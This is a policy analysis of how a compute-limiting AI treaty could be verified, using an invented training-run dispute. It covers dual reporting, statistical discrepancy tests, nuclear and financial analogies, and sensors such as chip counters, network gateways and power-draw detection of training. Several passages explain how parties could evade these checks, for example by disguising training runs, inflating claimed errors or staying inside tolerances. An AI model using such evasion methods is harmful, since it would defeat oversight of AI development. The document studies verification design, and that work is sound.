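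The United States came close to a system of this kind. Executive Order 14110 required cloud companies to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules. According to the law firm Baker Botts, these would require US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers' identities, keep records, and report foreign customers who trained large models that could aid malicious cyber activity. The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (KYC stands for "know your customer") was still not final in March 2025, two months after the order was revoked. As of July 2026, according to Avellar and Grunewald, US export regulations did not directly cover access to chips through the cloud, although Congress was considering a bill that would allow them to.

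Ansari concludes from the order that reporting by cloud companies is feasible to administer, though nobody tested its accuracy against uncooperative companies. A treaty about amounts of compute would need reports of those amounts, because a threshold based on cluster speed, like the one in the order, can miss large totals. The order covered clusters able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second. The invented cluster performs at most 4 × 10^19, so its operator would have had nothing to report, even though the cluster can pass 10^26 FLOP within 60 days.

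Jurisdiction is also a difficulty. Erben and colleagues note that around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, where a European regulator cannot easily compel operators to report. They suggest that developers could instead ask their operators for records and submit them voluntarily. Under a treaty, each state could require the operators on its territory to report to it, and could then forward the reports to the verifier.

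### When the operator belongs to the developer

Several of the largest AI developers own their data centres or have close ties to a cloud company. Heim and colleagues argue that such companies must not avoid reporting by calling their computing internal. I agree, but a report from the developer's own data-centre division is not a second source. Erben and colleagues similarly consider operator data less valuable when the developer and operator are closely integrated.

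Comparing two reports is a useful check only if their errors are independent. Suppose the invented operator were a subsidiary and copied its utilisation figure from the developer's dashboard. Both reports would give 38.6%, whether or not the figure was right. The same would happen if an unrelated operator asked its customer for the number. The verifier should therefore ask where each figure came from as well as which company signed the report. If every record of a run comes from one corporate group, the second source has to be outside the group, such as the electricity supplier, the chip seller or the verifier's own instruments.

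### Nuclear material, chemicals and derivatives

Other regimes have compared reports from both sides of a transaction for decades. Whenever nuclear material changes hands, the shipper reports the quantity in each batch, the receiving plant measures it again, and the gap between the two figures is called the shipper-receiver difference. The standard safeguards agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which dates from the early 1970s, requires procedures for identifying and evaluating these differences.

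The IAEA keeps countries' accounting data confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the two figures disagree. One large difference became public in January 2003, when Japanese officials disclosed that the reprocessing plant at Tokai had recovered about 206 kg less plutonium over some 25 years than the spent fuel should have contained, a shortfall of about 3%. Reactor operators calculate the amount of plutonium in spent fuel from how the fuel was used, and the reprocessing plant measures it after dissolving the fuel. The officials attributed part of the shortfall to plutonium in waste and to radioactive decay, and part to calculations that had been too high from the start. A verifier who checks an architecture-based estimate against operators' logs similarly compares a calculation with a measurement.

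The Chemical Weapons Convention requires both importing and exporting states to report trade in certain chemicals that have military and civilian uses. The convention lists these chemicals in schedules, and states declare their imports and exports of them for the past calendar year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then compares the total quantities declared by the two sides. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* defines a "transfer discrepancy" as a mismatch between these totals for a chemical in Schedule 2 or 3.

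For Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry often makes in bulk, the convention counts a difference as a discrepancy only if it exceeds 30 tonnes. The number of discrepancies therefore depends partly on where the states set this tolerance. The annual report that the OPCW published in 2024 still has a section on discrepancies. Some have ordinary explanations, such as a shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January, goods that pass through a third country, or a customs code that covers several products. The cause is also hard to trace from annual totals, because they don't show which shipment the other side left out.

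Much more public data is available under the European Union's rules on derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Under the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR), both parties to a contract report it to a database called a trade repository. The repositories first pair the two reports and then check whether their contents match. Pairing depends on both parties using the same transaction identifier, and matching depends on the individual fields agreeing (Finberg, 2025).

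In the first official figures to become public, 40% of swaps were properly matched, according to FX Markets' *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%*. The other 60% were not, although both parties to each swap had signed the same contract and were legally required to report it.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA)'s *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026) shows a large recent improvement. In mid-2024, about 30% of records were unpaired, and 55% had differences in the number of open positions that two trading partners reported. Both shares had fallen to between 10% and 12% by the end of 2025. They are not comparable with the older rate of 40%, which also required the records' contents to match.

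### What caused most of the mismatches

ESMA attributes much of the improvement to standard formats. New rules in 2024 introduced one file template for all repositories and a global product identifier for derivatives that lacked a standard code. Authorities in 18 countries also contacted 86 reporting firms about 228 problems, and within a year the number of misreported derivatives had fallen by at least half for 149 of those problems.

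It is hard to say how much each measure contributed. The starting figures date from just after the new rules took effect, when firms were still adapting their systems, so part of the fall may have come from firms completing the changeover. A new file format would have given people who wanted to hide trades no reason to stop, so the size and speed of the fall suggest that most of the mismatches came from incompatible or careless reporting. Regulators punished very little of this reporting. In 2024 they imposed two sanctions or other measures across the EU for breaches of the reporting duty, with fines totalling €90,000.

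ESMA says that when the two sides report different numbers of trades or positions, it cannot assign the error to either side in advance, and regulators may have to contact both. An AI treaty should take the same approach. Otherwise, the party that reports first or more confidently will seem to be the honest one.

Double reporting is expensive. About 184,000 counterparties reported under EMIR in 2025, and ESMA is now reviewing EMIR and two related sets of EU rules for duplication to remove, guided by a "report once" principle. An AI treaty would have far fewer reporting parties, so two reports for each run would be affordable. Each party should still report only what it knows first-hand. If an operator had to report the number of training tokens, it would have to copy the developer's figure, and the verifier would have two reports from the same source.

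### Is the difference larger than chance?

Good forms remove many mismatches, but measurements will still differ. Erben and colleagues suggest treating the hardware-based and architecture-based estimates as evidence of non-compliance if they differ more than tenfold. That would catch absurd declarations, but near a threshold it is far too loose. A verifier can do better by comparing the difference with the errors in the two figures:

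z = (A − B) / √(a² + b²)

A and B are the reported totals, and a and b are their standard errors. A standard error is the typical size of a figure's random error. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the figure lands within one standard error of the truth about two-thirds of the time. The square root is the standard error of the difference between A and B, provided the two errors are independent.

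In the invented dispute, the operator's 1.0 × 10^26 has a standard error of 10%, or 1.0 × 10^25. The developer's 8.0 × 10^25 has a standard error of 5%, or 0.4 × 10^25. The combined standard error is:

√(1.0² + 0.4²) × 10^25 = 1.08 × 10^25

The difference of 2.0 × 10^25 is 1.86 times its standard error. If both parties had measured the same thing without bias, chance would produce a difference at least this large in this direction about 3% of the time.

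Whether this counts as an alarm depends on the threshold the regime has chosen. A one-sided test at the 5% level, which checks only for declarations that are too low, raises an alarm above 1.645 standard errors, so the developer would have to explain itself. A two-sided test at the same level, which checks for differences in either direction, raises an alarm only above 1.96, so the developer would not have to explain itself. The same is true under a rule of three standard errors, which is common in industrial quality control.

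The rival state gave no standard error for its claim of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the verifier cannot test the claim in this way. But the rented chips would have needed a utilisation of 72% to perform that much computation. The operator measured 48%, with a standard error of just under five percentage points, so 72% is five standard errors above the operator's figure. Unless the operator's logs are badly wrong, the rival state can be right only if the developer also used other chips.

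### False alarms and missed violations

A test can flag an honest report or miss a false one. With a fixed measurement error, reducing one kind of mistake increases the other. Suppose 40 pairs of reports arrive each year under the invented treaty, all with the same measurement errors as in the dispute. In two of the pairs, the developer has understated its compute by 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Alarm level | Expected false alarms a year | Chance of catching each false report |
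|---|---|---|
| 1.645 standard errors (one-sided 5%) | 1.9 | 58% |
| 3 standard errors | 0.05 | 13% |

At the 5% level, the verifier would expect about two false alarms and one correct alarm each year. Most alarms would therefore be false, so treating one as a finding of guilt would be unfair. With a threshold of three standard errors, the verifier would expect a false alarm about once in 20 years, but would miss roughly seven out of eight understatements of this size.

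Better measurement can solve this problem, but moving the alarm level cannot. A test with a 5% false alarm rate catches 95% of false reports only if they understate compute by at least 3.3 combined standard errors, which here is 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the operator halved its standard error to 5%, the combined standard error would fall to 0.64 × 10^25 FLOP and the smallest understatement the test could catch at these rates would fall to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The gap in the dispute would then be 3.1 combined standard errors, which would raise an alarm under either rule.

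The verifier must set the standard errors itself. It should base them on trials in which the true amount of compute is known, and accept a party's larger value only with evidence. Otherwise, a party could hide a conflict by claiming a large error. If the developer claimed an error of 25% instead of 5%, the same difference would be only 0.9 standard errors, and the test would no longer flag it.

### Random errors cancel and systematic errors add up

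The test assumes that errors are random, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If a log records utilisation once a minute, for instance, some readings will fall in busy moments and others in pauses, and the errors will largely cancel over 60 days. A systematic error, such as one caused by a wrong peak rate or a badly calibrated counter, pushes every reading the same way, so taking more readings will not reveal it.

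Systematic differences could explain the whole hypothetical dispute even if no one lied. If the operator's logs include recomputation and the developer's total does not, repeating about three-quarters of the forward pass would account for the gap. So would the 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP of synthetic data generation, if part of it ran on the same chips. The value of 1.86 means only that random error is an unlikely explanation, so the verifier should ask about these causes before suspecting fraud.

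Small biases are hard to see in one report but become visible over many. Suppose a developer's figures are always 4% too low, and the combined standard error of each pair is 10%. A single pair gives a value of only 0.4, which no sensible rule would flag. But when the verifier adds up n pairs for runs of equal size, the bias grows in proportion to n, while the random error grows only with the square root of n. The value for the total is:

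z = 0.4 × √n

The standardized running total of the discrepancies passes 1.645 after 17 pairs and 3 after 57, so a verifier who tracks it would eventually notice a problem they would never see by judging each pair separately. Tracking the total also guards against a party that knows the tolerance and deliberately stays inside it.

However, a running total cannot show whose figures are biased. An operator whose counters always read 4% too high would produce the same result. Comparing the developer with several operators, and each operator with several developers, can help identify the source. If one operator's figures are high for every customer, its counters are probably at fault. At one or two frontier runs a year, a single developer would need many years to accumulate 17 pairs, so the verifier should include the developer's smaller runs.

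### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors apply the same reasoning to the contents of a whole plant. At regular intervals, the operator measures its stock and compares it with what the books say should be there:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result is almost never exactly zero, even if nobody has stolen anything, because every term contains measurement error. Inspectors therefore divide the result by its standard error, as the verifier does with the difference between two compute reports.

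The method works less well as plants get bigger. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives 1% as the expected standard error for a plutonium reprocessing plant. For a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, that is 80 kg, ten times the amount at which the IAEA can no longer rule out a bomb. If the accounts are balanced once a year and the false alarm rate is 5%, a loss must reach about 260 kg to have a 95% chance of being detected. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals, cameras and more frequent balances. Compute reports have the same problem of scale. The operator's standard error of 10% amounts to 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which equals the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

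Compute also lacks a closing stock, an inventory that can be measured at the end of an accounting period. When nuclear accounts are ambiguous, Baker and colleagues note, the IAEA usually has the plant's inventory established again, which is slow and costly but possible because the material still exists. A verifier can recount chips, but the operations they performed leave no material to measure, so checking past work depends on logs, on instruments that were running at the time, or on repeating part of the computation. Lodging hashes during the run therefore matters more for compute than it would for plutonium.

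### Choosing the tolerance

The parties can use statistics to work out how many false alarms and missed violations a given tolerance will produce, but how many of each to accept is a political choice. A state that fears a rival's secret progress will want a sensitive test, while a developer that fears inspections of its trade secrets will want a lenient one. The parties should choose the tolerance before any results arrive, because afterwards each would know which one suited it. In the invented dispute, the developer would argue for three standard errors and the rival state for 5%.

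The right threshold also depends on what an alarm leads to. Two false alarms a year are acceptable for catching more than half of the serious understatements if each alarm leads only to a written question, but they are much harder to justify if it leads to inspectors in the data centre or a public accusation. The treaty could therefore require an explanation when the discrepancy exceeds 1.645 standard errors and a formal inquiry when it exceeds 3. The invented developer, at 1.86, would have to explain its utilisation figure and hand over the logs whose hashes it had submitted.

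Whether two reports agree within a set tolerance is a separate question from whether the run exceeded the limit of 10^26 FLOP. Reports of 1.3 × 10^26 and 1.4 × 10^26 might agree within the tolerance, and both put the run over the limit. Reports of 2 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 would conflict badly, even though neither figure is near the limit. The verifier should spend most effort where the choice between two reports changes a party's duties. A large discrepancy far below the limit can be handled as a routine correction, unless it suggests that someone has left out a run.

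## Measuring compute use at the data centre

In the invented dispute, the operator's logs show 48% utilisation, while the developer's total implies 38.6%. Each company controls the equipment behind its own figure, so a verifier that trusts neither has to take its own measurements. It could count the chips, read their internal counters, record the data they exchange or meter their electricity use. No international agreement uses these methods to check compute yet, and most of the evidence about them comes from single chips or simulations.

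Some methods bound the amount of computation, while others show only what kind of work the chips did. Workload classification uses signals such as power draw or network traffic to distinguish training from other computing. It can expose an undeclared training run, but it does not give a total in FLOP.

| Method | What it records | What it can settle | Main source of error | Readiness in December 2026 | Whom the verifier must trust |
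|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Number, type and hours of use | A ceiling on the amount | Wrong peak rate | Usable now | Its own inspectors |
| Counters in the chip | Operations performed | Amount, including recomputation | False readings | Counters exist, but secure ones need years of work | Chip designer, factory, writers of the chip's software |
| Attestation | A signed account of code, model and data | Kind of work, and amount by calculation | Security flaws in the chip | Limited versions exist | The same as for counters |
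| Taps between chips | Data that chips exchange | Kind of work | Links without a tap, encryption | Research | Builder of the tap |
| Gateway at the cluster's edge | Hashes of all traffic in and out | Neither directly | Links that bypass it | Design only | Guards of the building |
| Current probe on a chip | Changes in electric current | Kind of work | A bad baseline recording | Laboratory tests | Builder of the probe, whoever controls the baseline |
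| Power meter for a building | Total power draw | Kind of work, and amount only loosely | Unknown energy per operation | Meters exist, but the analysis is new | Builder and guards of the meter |

### Counting the chips

Inspectors can already count chips, check serial numbers and confirm when the chips were running. Baker and colleagues suggest fitting electricity meters to the units that distribute power to the servers, and using cameras and special packaging to reveal any tampering. Together, these checks give the number of active chip-hours. Inspectors could also visit a data centre during construction to rule out hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

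The verifier also needs to know the chips' peak rate. A manufacturer from the developer's country might help the developer cheat, so the verifier could compare the chips with known ones, or take a sample apart and examine the circuits.

In the invented dispute, a chip count would confirm the ceiling of 2.07 × 10^26 FLOP but would not show how much of it the developer used. If the developer had rented only 19,000 of the same chips, the ceiling for 60 days would have been 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP, provided that the peak rate was for the fastest number format the chips support. A count alone would then prove that the run stayed below the limit, so a treaty could exempt small clusters from further measurement.

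### Counters and signed statements from the chip

According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and power. These counters are the weakest form of metering against cheating, because engineers built them to find faults and people can access them through the chip's firmware (its built-in control software).

Some proposed designs are more secure. One would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. Another would put a separate monitoring processor in a sealed enclosure with the chip. Ansari found no working prototype of such meters, and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and wide deployment another four years. On that estimate, if work began in January 2027, secure counters would come into wide use between mid-2032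 and early 2035.

Attestation provides more information than counting. The chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about what it is or what it ran, and anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has altered the statement. Baker and colleagues describe certificates confirming that a model came from particular code and data. The verifier could then calculate the number of operations from the code. The record is complete only if the chip cannot run without issuing certificates. Secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software, might ensure this.

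Chip signatures give a more direct view of the work than any other method, but they are only as reliable as the chip that makes them. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind, according to Baker and colleagues. A flaw in the circuits usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A state would also have to trust a chip whose designer and manufacturer may be in a rival country.

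### Recording network traffic

A network tap copies data from a cable. Baker and colleagues propose taps that record a random sample of the data that chips exchange, so that a verifier can compare the sample with what the declared work should produce. Covering every link would require redesigning some of the hardware, because the fastest connections are often proprietary or built into the same package as the chips. Taps further from the chips are easier to install but record less. The data also has to be unencrypted, unless the operator shares the keys.

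Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway that records everything entering and leaving a cluster. It would work as follows:

1. Every cable to the outside world passes through the gateway, and guards or cameras ensure that there are no others.
2. The gateway standardises the timing and technical headers of the data packets, so that nobody can use them to carry hidden messages.
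3. It computes a hash of the contents and sends only the hash to the verifier, while the operator stores the contents.
4. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching contents to a secure facility for checking.

The number of checks does not depend on the volume of traffic. If a share p of the records is false, the chance that k random checks will find at least one is:

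1 − (1 − p)^k

With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreports one record in a thousand.

The gateway is meant to stop the results of secret training from leaving the data centre unnoticed. It does not count operations or prevent the training itself. A secretly trained model could stay inside the building, but its answers to outside users would have to pass through the gateway. The design covers clusters that answer requests from customers, so a cluster used only for training would need its own study. Nobody has built the device yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

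### What electricity reveals about the amount of compute

Every operation uses energy, so an electricity meter might seem the natural instrument for measuring compute. The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies widely. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, split a chip's energy use into three parts:

total energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead

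The same electricity meter reading can come from very different amounts of computing. The meter gives only the total, which includes overhead, the electricity that the equipment uses for everything except computing, such as cooling and idling. The energy per operation also varies. On Nvidia A100 chips, it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the number format and partly on the numbers in the calculation. Even within a single 16-bit format, the highest value was twice the lowest.

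The verifier can still calculate an upper limit:

hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in the energy of the declared work + uncertainty in the overhead) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Kimpson and colleagues express the limit on hidden work as a share of the machine's full-speed capacity. In the worst case the share is 1.16, so the meter cannot rule out a hidden workload larger than the machine's normal capacity. The share can exceed 1 because chips work faster in some number formats than in the declared one. The 1.16 figure is a cautious upper bound, and perhaps no real workload could reach it. But in a test, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 of capacity without raising energy use above an honest level.

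More information lowers the bound. Each row below adds a condition to those above it, and the last column multiplies each share by the invented cluster's capacity of 2.07 × 10^26 FLOP.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden share it cannot exclude | On the invented cluster |
|---|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at the same clock speed | 0.34 | 7.1 × 10^25 |
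| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as two AI workloads from the tests | 0.071 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| The chips stay in use throughout, so their overhead varies less | 0.059 | 1.2 × 10^25 |

Only the first row is close to what a verifier could achieve now. Nobody can yet reliably observe the clock speed from outside the chip, and without that measurement, re-running the work would leave the hidden share at about 1. The last two rows depend on assumptions about what a cheating party would do.

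The column for the invented cluster is only an illustration, because Kimpson and colleagues measured individual chips and give no formula for a whole building. They also read the energy from a counter inside the chip. An external meter would add its own errors and include energy used for cooling and lost in power conversion, which would widen the bound. Electricity is therefore useful mainly as a check on other records when measuring the amount of compute.

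### Recognising training by its current

Electricity use is better evidence of the kind of work a chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) attached a current probe to the power supply of a single chip and made 1,610 recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of computing. Of these recordings, 680 involved attempts to disguise the work. Gargiulo and Kulp fitted a classifier (software that sorts recordings into types) to examples of each kind of work.

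In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), the classifier was 97% accurate on model families that were not in its examples. When training was disguised in a way the examples did not cover, it detected only 48% to 88% of that training. Adding a test for individual parameter updates raised detection to at least 98%, but relying on examples is still risky because a verifier cannot collect examples of every disguise that someone may invent.

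Kimpson therefore tested a method that needs only recordings of permitted work. He clamped a current-sensing coil around the supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current across 62 runs. The AI workloads all used the same small model, with 168 million parameters. He fitted the software to recordings of the declared work, which was idling and inference, and set it to flag any five-second window that looked different.

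The software flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm when it flagged three of five successive windows. The monitor detected all 188 training episodes hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

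These results are impressive for a single chip, but the false-alarm rate remains uncertain. The chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the only alarm came while it was idle. The remaining half-hour of inference produced no alarms, but a test that short cannot rule out a true rate of up to about six an hour. Even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 4,500 an hour across the invented cluster's 40,000 chips. A large training run uses thousands of chips at once, so a verifier might respond only when many chips raise alarms together, though Kimpson did not test this.

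### When the baseline is wrong

The whole method depends on the baseline recording of permitted work. If the recording leaves out a declared activity, the monitor will usually raise constant alarms. When Kimpson left idling out of the baseline, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. This is a nuisance, but the verifier can at least tell that something is wrong.

A corrupt recording is more dangerous because the monitor can fail silently. It then misses hidden training and raises no alarm on declared work, so the verifier has no reason to doubt it. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recording and spread it over several sessions. (Baselines from a single day flagged 29% of ordinary inference on other days.)

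The verifier should also periodically run known training on the chip to check that the monitor flags it. This test would have exposed one silently failing monitor, which flagged only 0.17% of such training. Another monitor still flagged ordinary training but missed a disguised run, so the test must use training that is as hard to recognise as what a cheat would hide.

An alarm means only that the current did not match the declaration. In Kimpson's experiment, alarms were also raised by test programs that did no AI work, such as large matrix multiplications, and by a training process that discarded all its updates to the model. A verifier should treat an alarm as a reason to ask questions and would need other evidence to estimate how much compute the undeclared work used.

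### Detecting training from a building's power draw

A single power meter for a whole building would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and then start again, about once a second. The building's power draw rises and falls in the same rhythm. Inference has no steady rhythm because the mix of requests keeps changing.

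*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software to find the rhythm that AI training produces in a data centre's power use. The rhythm's frequency drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so a search for one fixed frequency can miss it. The software instead tracks the frequency's most likely path over time, using a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave searches.

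In tests on simulated power data, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The meter needed to take only two readings a second. A 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day across 288 five-minute periods, so the verifier would have to combine results over longer periods.

Combining results over time also helps detect disguised training runs. The most effective of eight disguise strategies escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the software detected at least 87% of runs that used it, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small training experiments, this strategy also raised the compute needed to reach the same quality by 93% to 267%, which would be a serious drawback under a treaty that limits compute.

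Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre. Their simulation gave the main job 90% of the AI equipment's peak power, so it does not show whether the software would find a training run that used a small part of a busy site. Other machinery with a similar rhythm could also trigger the software.

### Compute accounting, step by step

Compute accounting means checking that the declared uses of a cluster add up to all the work it could have done. A verifier who finds a large unexplained remainder can ask about it without knowing what the hidden work was. Baker and colleagues set out three ways to do this accounting.

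The simplest compares chip-hours:

1. Measure how many chip-hours the cluster was active. The invented cluster ran for 57.6 million.
2. Confirm that the declared work took place, for example by re-running parts of it, and count its operations.
3. Calculate how many chip-hours this work should have taken at an efficient level of utilisation.
4. Subtract the result from the measured total.

The third step uses this formula:

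chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

If the verifier assumes that an efficient developer would reach 50% utilisation, the declared 8.0 × 10^25 FLOP would account for 44.4 million chip-hours and leave 13.2 million, or 23%, unexplained. If the verifier assumes 40%, only 2.0 million remain unexplained. Assuming 50% makes it harder to hide compute use, but it also makes an inefficient developer look dishonest. Baker and colleagues suggest setting a fair value using data from similar clusters and mathematical models of the workload. The verifier could also help developers reach that value, although this might give a rival useful technology.

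The verifier could instead count the operations that the hardware performed. It would estimate them from power draw and compare them with the declared operations, after an allowance for recomputation:

operations explained = declared operations × agreed ratio of hardware operations to counted operations

The operator's 48% corresponds to 1.0 × 10^26 hardware operations. If the agreed ratio is 1, which allows no recomputation, 2.0 × 10^25 of these operations are unexplained. If it is 1.2, about 0.4 × 10^25 are unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could set the ratio in advance and forbid developers to exceed it. Banning recomputation would simplify the calculation but make training much less efficient.

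The weak part of this method is the estimate of hardware operations. In 2025, Baker and colleagues thought a model of a chip's energy use might give small errors for a known workload. Measurements on A100 chips, published in a 2026 paper that Baker co-authored, show how large the errors can be when someone tries to hide work. The method may therefore not be usable until there are secure counters or a way to observe clock speed.

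A third version of the sum counts the chip-hours in which the power draw or network traffic matched a declared workload. Kimpson's current monitor could supply this evidence. The main danger is that someone could imitate the expected pattern, and researchers have not established how hard that would be. This method works well alongside the chip-hour comparison, because a developer that found a way to use its chips more efficiently than the verifier assumed would probably change the pattern too.

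Even good accounting will leave a few per cent of capacity unexplained, and this gap matters more in a larger fleet. Over 60 days, 5% of the hypothetical cluster's capacity is 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. For 400,000 of the same chips, it is 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for an undeclared run to reach the threshold. A treaty should therefore set the tolerance in FLOP as well as in per cent.

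### Devices that rivals can both trust

If a state installs its own sensors in a rival's data centre, the host will worry about espionage or sabotage, but if the host builds them, the verifying state will worry about false readings. Baker and colleagues recommend that all parties use one simple, public design, perhaps developed jointly. The host could watch the sensors being made, scan each one and take some apart. The verifying state would need a supply chain it trusted and regular access to the sensors to check for tampering.

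Taking apart a random sample of devices is likely to reveal widespread manipulation. If one device in ten has a hidden function, opening 30 of them gives a 96% chance of finding at least one. But if only one of 1,000 devices has a hidden function, the chance is 3%. The host therefore also needs to control what the devices can send. It could keep them off the internet and have inspectors read them on site under supervision, as the IAEA does with its equipment.

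A sensor with a few parts is much easier to inspect than a chip with billions of transistors. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey concluding that no single technique can give sufficient assurance about a chip against a highly capable opponent. Their gateway avoids this problem because neither side has to trust the other's processors. A passive splitter divides the light in an optical fibre, so the operator receives a copy of every hash sent to the verifier. The operator can then compute the hashes itself and confirm that the device sent nothing else.

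Sealed enclosures can protect sensors after installation. A tamper-proof enclosure prevents interference, while a tamper-evident one only reveals it afterwards. Tamper-evident enclosures are far easier to build, and Ansari argues that they are the right standard for AI agreements, as they are for nuclear inspections. However, they work only if someone checks the seals regularly and the treaty sets consequences for broken ones. Otherwise, an operator could break a seal, claim it was an accident and lose only the sensor's data.

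### Giving an answer without giving away secrets

Sensor readings can reveal more than a treaty requires. Kimpson and colleagues note that researchers have worked out the structure of AI models from the magnetic emissions of chips. Power records would also show how efficiently a company trains its models, which its competitors would like to know, and when a military site is busy.

Baker and colleagues suggest analysing such material in a trusted cluster, a small computing facility that both sides help secure. The verifier would supply and operate the computers. The host would control the surrounding building and everything that left it, including people and radio signals. Sensor readings, code and logs would go in, and only an agreed answer would come out. In the invented dispute, that answer would be whether the counted operations exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

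The host could work out the expected answer in advance and confirm that the facility released nothing more. But many answers that are harmless on their own can together reveal a secret. If the verifier could keep changing the limit in its question, it could find the developer's utilisation to within about 0.1 percentage points from ten yes-or-no answers. A treaty should fix the questions and the number of times the verifier may ask them.

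The facility also needs to be able to answer "inconclusive", as well as "yes" or "no". If the evidence puts a run between 9.5 × 10^25 and 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, it is not precise enough to support either "yes" or "no". The sealed data should remain available until the parties can no longer challenge the result, because they cannot find a mistake from a one-word answer alone.

Some military work might not need to enter this system. Baker and colleagues point out that operators can run non-AI workloads on processors not specialised for AI. If a treaty covered only AI chips, a state could keep its classified simulations on other machines. The simulations would run somewhat slower, but the parties would avoid a dispute about what an inspector may examine.

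### What the sensors show in the invented dispute

Suppose that the parties had installed jointly trusted sensors before the run, and that the treaty has adopted the European Commission's exemption for recomputation. The sensors and workload records show that the operator's 48% included recomputed activations. Without them, the counted utilisation is between 40% and 44%:

- 2.07 × 10^26 × 40% = 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP
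- 2.07 × 10^26 × 44% = 9.1 × 10^25 FLOP

If the 48% was exact, this range means that the chips repeated between about a quarter and three-fifths of each forward pass. The operator's logs were accurate, but they included this repeated computation, which the treaty does not count. The developer's figure of 8.0 × 10^25 is now only slightly below the measured range. The rival state's claim requires 72%, which is far above the range, so the claim cannot describe training on these chips alone.

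The whole range is below the treaty's limit, but its upper end is only 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP away from it. Power readings could not guarantee such a small margin, because even under the most favourable assumptions of Kimpson and colleagues, 1.2 × 10^25 hardware operations could stay hidden on a cluster of this size. The result therefore depends on the workload records, which the verifier has to test for accuracy. Sensors in one building also cannot rule out training elsewhere, and measurement cannot settle whether the 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP used to generate synthetic data should count.

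## Re-running parts of a disputed training run

The sensor readings in the invented dispute imply that the run used between 8.3 × 10^25 and 9.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but only if the records of what the chips were doing are true. A verifier can test those records by repeating some of the work. Repeating all of it would take 40,000 chips another 60 days and would give whoever did it a copy of the developer's model. Repeating a small part takes far less compute, and is possible because developers save their progress during training.

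A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training. It holds the parameters and the optimizer state, a set of running averages that the training software uses to decide how far to adjust each parameter. Developers save checkpoints so that a run can continue after a chip fails. A checkpoint, the code, the random numbers and the next batches of data determine the next checkpoint, apart from small rounding differences. A verifier can therefore start from one checkpoint, rerun the training steps up to the next, and compare the result with the checkpoint the developer saved.

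### Early methods

In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues turned this idea into a method called proof-of-learning. The developer logs its checkpoints and the data it used between them, and the verifier re-runs the segments in which the parameters changed most, since honest training usually changes them only a little at a time. In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud introduced proof-of-training-data, which tests whether each checkpoint has partly memorised the data the model had supposedly just seen. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have since demonstrated practical attacks on methods of this kind.

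Choi and colleagues also distinguished two properties a verifier should look for. A declaration is faithful if running the declared work produces the declared results, and unique if nobody could feasibly have produced the declaration without doing the work. Re-running tests only faithfulness. To establish uniqueness, Baker and colleagues suggest extra conditions, such as starting parameters and a data order that are verifiably random. Random starting parameters are especially useful in a dispute about how much compute was used, because they show that the run did not continue from an older model whose compute should also count. A random data order is harder to require in reinforcement learning, where the model generates training data as it goes. Researchers have tested these conditions in only a few experiments, so a new kind of forgery might still get past them.

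### Refereed delegation

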